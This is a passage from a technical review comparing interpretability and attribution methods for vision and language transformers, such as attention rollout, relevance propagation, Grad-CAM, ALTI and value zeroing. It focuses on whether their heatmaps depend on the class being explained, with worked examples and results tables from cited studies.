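| Relevance propagation, last attention layer only | 50.49 | 50.49 | 19.64 | 19.64 |
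| Their own method | 54.16 | 55.04 | 17.03 | 16.04 |

Rollout and last-layer attention produce one map per image, so they have no separate result for the true class. Both relevance-propagation variants start from the chosen class, but choosing a different class barely changed their results.

The two heatmaps for an image can differ only if the model misclassified it, so the effect of the target on those images is larger than the differences in the table. If the model misclassified a fifth of the images, for example, the rise from 54.16 to 55.04 would be a rise of about 4.4 points on those images. The largest change for relevance propagation, 0.01, would still be only 0.05.

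Grad-CAM's scores did depend on the target, but rollout performed much better in both directions. This may be partly because Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks. Chefer and colleagues had to adapt it by treating the classification token's attention in the last layer as a feature map.

Replacing the gradients in their own method with the attention weights changed the results for the predicted class only a little, from 54.16 to 52.88 on one test and from 17.03 to 18.23 on the other. That version beat rollout on only one of the two tests.

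Similar heatmaps for two classes can be correct. If a picture contains one dog, the logits for "beagle" and "basset" probably depend on much the same pixels. Pictures with two different objects are a better test, because the evidence for each class should be in a different place. In the examples that Chefer and colleagues show, most methods produced similar maps for both objects. The exceptions were their own method and Grad-CAM, whose maps they did not find convincing. A few chosen pictures can't show how often methods produce similar maps for different objects, and in later measurements by Jo and colleagues, the maps from Chefer and colleagues' method also changed very little between the top two classes.

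### How the chosen class gets lost

Some rules that make heatmaps look cleaner also make them depend less on the class being explained. Two examples are Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, and the z⁺-rule, a version of relevance propagation that shares relevance only among positive contributions.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) summarise two earlier explanations of what such rules do. Nie, Zhang and Patel argued in 2018 that Guided Backpropagation partly recovers the input image. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf showed in 2020 that the z⁺-rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix without negative entries. A long product of such matrices approaches rank 1, so all starting vectors converge to the same direction.

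Suppose, for example, that each layer has two units, and each unit passes 2/3 of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 1/3 to the other unit in the layer below.

| Layers passed | Starting from class A | Starting from class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| 4 | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) |

After four layers, the two classes have almost the same map. Negative shares can keep the maps different. If each unit passed on shares of 2 and −1, which also add up to 1, class A would give (5, −4) after two layers and class B would give (−4, 5). But the scores are then large and nearly cancel, which is the noise that the positive-only rules were meant to remove.

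Zheng and colleagues offer a broader explanation that also covers Guided Backpropagation. In a layer of many ReLU units whose weight vectors point in random directions, an input activates only the units whose vectors point roughly the same way as the input. Ordinary backpropagation adds these vectors with positive and negative coefficients. If a rule removes the negative coefficients, the remaining vectors all lie on the input's side, and with enough units their weighted sum points almost exactly along the input. The heatmap therefore looks like the picture. A second theorem gives conditions under which alignment in one layer improves alignment in the layer below.

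They use this to explain why randomising a network's weights hardly changes the maps. They don't apply it to changing the class, but the same reasoning suggests why that hardly changes the maps either. Another class supplies different coefficients. After the negative ones are removed, what remains is again a positive mixture of the same active vectors.

The theory fits a random network better than a trained one. When Zheng and colleagues applied the modified rules to more layers of the image classifier VGG16, the maps resembled the input more closely, but the resemblance was weaker with trained weights than with random ones. For one picture of a bird, the trained network's maps kept the bird's edges but lost the leaves and branches behind it. So the maps contained information about what the network had learned to use, even if they contained little about the choice between classes.

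Another experiment suggests that the collapse to a single direction is only part of the explanation. Replacing weights in the upper layers with random values left the maps largely intact, but setting most of those weights to zero removed much of their content. According to Zheng and colleagues, neither change would affect the maps if the collapse were the only cause.

They conclude that these methods show which input information the model used, not how important each input was. If so, the heatmaps show nearly the same thing as information-flow methods, although the heatmaps are computed starting from a chosen output.

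### Subtracting the other classes

One remedy is to also compute relevance for the competing classes and subtract it from the target class's relevance. Chefer and colleagues mention Contrastive LRP (2018) and Softmax-Gradient LRP (2019), which both do this. Softmax-Gradient LRP takes its starting values from the gradient of the softmax, which gives more weight to competing classes that the model rates as more likely.

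In the example above, subtracting class B's map from class A's after four layers leaves about (0.012, −0.012). The signs are right again, because the first unit favours class A and the second favours class B. But the difference is tiny compared with the original scores, and every further layer divides it by three. Rescaling the heatmap to full brightness hides how small the difference was and how much of it was numerical error.

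Subtraction also removes evidence that the classes share. If a dog's fur raises the logits for "beagle" and "basset" equally, the contrastive map leaves the fur blank. That is correct for explaining why the model gave one breed a higher score than the other, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know why the model predicted a dog breed at all.

### The dispute over attention weights

The best-known debate about target-independent scores began with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. Many of these networks combine the words with a single attention layer before classifying the text, and researchers often presented the layer's weights as an explanation of the prediction.

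Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation*. They compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, and found mostly weak correlations. They also searched for very different attention weights that left a prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. They argued that if two sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither can be the reason for it.

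The small transformer from the section on target dependence shows why the choice of output matters to this argument. At the input (1, 1), its classification token gives each input token an attention weight of 1/2. Changing the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 leaves output A at 1, because A has levelled off, but moves output B from 0 to 1.6. Looking only at A would therefore suggest that the weights don't matter.

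Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers and recorded whether the decision changed. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, but there were many exceptions. Ranking the weights by gradients often predicted their effects better than ranking them by size. This result is relevant to target dependence because only the gradients depend on the decision.

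In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second set of weights does not refute the first. They also pointed out that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each input while keeping the rest of the network fixed, which does not show that a model trained as a whole would arrive at such weights.

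Their experiments supported part of this reply. On some of the datasets, a model that gave every word equal attention was almost as accurate, so those datasets could not be used to test whether attention explains predictions. They also gave a simpler model, which processed each word separately, either the original attention weights from trained models or the adversarial alternatives. The original weights helped it more, which suggests they carried information about which words were useful.

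*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* points out that gradient methods disagree considerably with each other, so a low correlation between attention and any one of them is weak evidence against attention.

The two sides were partly defending different claims. Attention weights can contain information about useful words without being the reason for a particular output. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) raised a more practical objection, that people who want to know which inputs mattered to a prediction should use methods designed to measure that.

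### Comparisons on text classifiers

Later information-flow methods measure more than attention weights, and some have outperformed gradient methods. Ferrando and colleagues compared ALTI with several other methods by removing the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how much the predicted class's probability fell. The table shows the average fall (higher is better) for BERT on three sets of reviews and on a task of predicting whether a missing verb is singular or plural.

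| Method | SST-2 (short film reviews) | Yelp | IMDB | Verb form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (norm) | 0.204 | 0.083 | 0.192 | 0.284 |
| Integrated Gradients (norm) | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

The best and worst methods are both target-independent and combine layers in the same way, so the difference between them comes from how they measure the mixing within each layer. Over all the models and datasets, ALTI beat the norm version of Integrated Gradients by 58% on this measure. ALTI also did 38% better when the model predicted from the highest-scoring tokens alone.

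However, the gradient methods could benefit little from their target in these tests. All four tasks have two classes, so the gradients of the two probabilities are exact opposites, and the gradient norm gives each word the same score for either class. Words such as "brilliant" and "dull" may both score highly, although deleting "dull" would make a favourable prediction more certain.

Keeping the signs might not have been enough to beat ALTI, given how poorly gradient times input did on GPT-2 in the tests by Arras and colleagues.

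ALTI could do well here without knowing the class partly because training had adapted each model to a single two-way decision, so the final representation that ALTI explains probably contained mostly information relevant to that decision. A general language model's final representation, by contrast, has to support a choice among tens of thousands of tokens.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports a similar result for value zeroing. BERT had to fill in a masked word, such as "was" or "were", in sentences where another word determined the correct form. The paper measured how much the probability of the correct form fell, relative to the incorrect one, when each input word was blanked out in turn. It then calculated the rank correlation between these effects and each method's scores.

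| Method | Original BERT | BERT trained further on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing did best, but its correlation of 0.31 is still weak, so its ranking often differed from the order in which the words mattered. The target-dependent methods also had a slightly different target from the test, since they explained the model's output for the correct word and the test measured that word against its alternative. Contrastive gradients would have matched the test better, and Yin and Neubig found that switching to a contrastive target can raise scores considerably on similar sentences.

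In one example, the model had to choose between "were" and "is" for the subject "pictures". Blanking out "pictures" removed nearly all of the model's confidence, and value zeroing ranked that word highest. The gradient methods tended to highlight "hat", a singular noun that could mislead the model about the verb. This shows that a target-dependent method can identify the wrong word even when the choice is clear, but this is only one example.

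### Finding the words that determine a translation

Sarti and colleagues compared attention with contrastive gradients on the harder task of finding the earlier words that a translation depends on. For example, "bow" in "Hand me that bow" should be translated into French as "arc" after a question about shooting, but as "ruban" after an offer to help with wrapping. They used 400 handcrafted examples with ambiguous words or pronouns, and 250 examples of film dialogue in which the gender of a French pronoun depended on an earlier sentence. Human annotators had marked the words that resolved each ambiguity.

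One attention score was the average weight over all heads and layers. Another came from the single head that agreed best with the annotators on each dataset. The gradient scores used two targets that compared the model's predictions with and without the earlier sentences. These were the change in the chosen word's probability and the divergence between the two predicted distributions.

The contrastive gradients were the most robust across the datasets. Finding the best attention head required the annotations, so it was not a realistic competitor. That head also lost the most accuracy when PECoRe had to identify the context-dependent words itself instead of receiving them from the annotators. A head that follows pronouns may be of little use for another kind of dependence.

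The design of the targets probably helped. When a model is about to write a French pronoun, it uses attention for everything it needs to predict the next word, including grammar and word order. A target that compares predictions with and without the earlier sentences isolates their effect.

All the methods varied a great deal from one example to the next, though, and the study measured agreement with people rather than faithfulness. The model did not always need the marked words. The larger of the two bilingual models needed the context to translate correctly in only 58% of the film examples, 31% of the handcrafted pronoun examples and 10% of the ambiguous-word examples. If a model writes the masculine pronoun by default, a faithful method need not highlight the word that justifies it. Sarti and colleagues report similar trends among translations that needed the context, so this is a less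 serious problem for their comparison.

### Recent tests

Tests from 2025 and 2026 do not show a consistent winner either. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared rollout and Grad-CAM on maps of defects in semiconductor wafers, applying each method to a type of network that suited it. The table shows the deletion score for the predicted class under two ways of removing pixels. Lower scores are better.

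| Method and network | Pixels set to zero | Pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout on ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Grad-CAM on Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Rollout was clearly best when the test replaced pixels with zeros, but its advantage disappeared when the test blurred them. Blurring may leave enough of a small defect for the classifier to recognise it. The methods were also run on different networks, so even the first column does not prove that rollout is better than Grad-CAM on the same model.

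For the ResNet, the Grad-CAM maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner of every wafer, which is an even more basic problem than insensitivity to the class. A method can therefore depend on the target in principle and still give almost no information about the input.

RISE, which averages the class probability over random masks, beat both methods on all four networks when the deletion test replaced pixels with zeros, scoring between 0.091 and 0.130. RISE is target-dependent, but it also resembles the deletion test more closely than the other two methods do, because it measures the class probability on masked inputs.

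On photographs of industrial products, the order changed again. Rollout had the worst deletion score, 0.770, against 0.413 to 0.671 for Grad-CAM on the other networks. Yet rollout's maps overlapped most with the actual defects, scoring 0.244 on a scale from 0 to 1, against at most 0.141 for Grad-CAM. A map can evidently locate a defect well without identifying the pixels the classifier relied on.

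Im and colleagues (2026) also favour a target-independent method. They report that their layer-selective rollout selected more useful image patches than rollout weighted by the gradients of the predicted class. If the small model used to select the patches predicts the wrong class, gradient weighting may favour patches that support the mistake, whereas their method does not depend on the predicted class. This could explain part of the result, but so could noise in the gradients.

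Arras and colleagues (2025) found that target-dependent methods performed very differently on language models. Given the same contrastive target on Llama 3.2 1B, the gradient norm did barely better than random scores, while AttnLRP usually found the verb's subject. A well-chosen target therefore did not make up for a poor way of distributing credit among the inputs.

### When is one map enough?

A target-independent score can be enough when the plausible targets depend on the same part of the input. In a picture with one object, that object usually provides the evidence for both the predicted class and its closest competitors. Chefer and colleagues used heatmaps to separate objects from their backgrounds in 4,276 ImageNet pictures. Rollout classified 73.5% of the pixels correctly, compared with 64.4% for Grad-CAM and 79.7% for their own method. A user may not need a separate map for each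 class to find an object in this way or to choose which patches to transmit.

Even when an image contains only one object, such as a dog, the map cannot show whether the dog's head counted for or against "beagle". It may show only that information from the head reached the classification token.

Target-independent scores also suit the study of context mixing itself. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* examined where BERT brings information about grammatical number (singular or plural) to a masked word. As a check, it trained separate classifiers to read the number from the masked word's representation at each layer. Value zeroing tended to give more credit to the word that determines the number in layers where the number was easier to read, with a correlation of 0.65. For gradient times input, the correlation was −0.96.

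The paper concludes that gradient methods are unreliable for analysing single layers, but the negative correlation could also arise because the two methods measure different things. The gradient measures how much the output still depends on the deciding word's representation, while value zeroing measures how much the current layer uses it. Once the information has reached the masked word, changing the deciding word's representation no longer affects the output much, so its gradient should shrink. A researcher studying how a layer combines tokens needs the value zeroing measurement.

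When a picture contains several objects, an attribution method needs a target to tell them apart. The Grid Pointing Game tests this by placing four pictures of different classes in a grid and scoring each class by the share of credit inside its picture. A target-independent method returns the same map for all four classes. If that map has no negative values, the four shares add up to 1, so the average score is exactly 1/4. A method must respond to the target to do better, however accurately it traces the information inside the network.

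Competing words cause the same difficulty in text. In the earlier three-token example, the ALTI scores were 2/3, 0 and 1/3, but the tokens' contributions to the logit of "cat" minus the logit of "dog" were 2, −1 and −1. Someone using ALTI to explain why the model might choose "cat" over "dog" would conclude that token 3 helped "cat" and token 2 had no effect, when both shifted the choice equally towards "dog".

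A target-dependent method does not guarantee a better explanation of why a model preferred one output over another. A simple check is to compute scores for both outputs on the same input. If a picture contains a dog and a cat and the heatmaps for the two labels look alike, the scores cannot explain why the model preferred one label.
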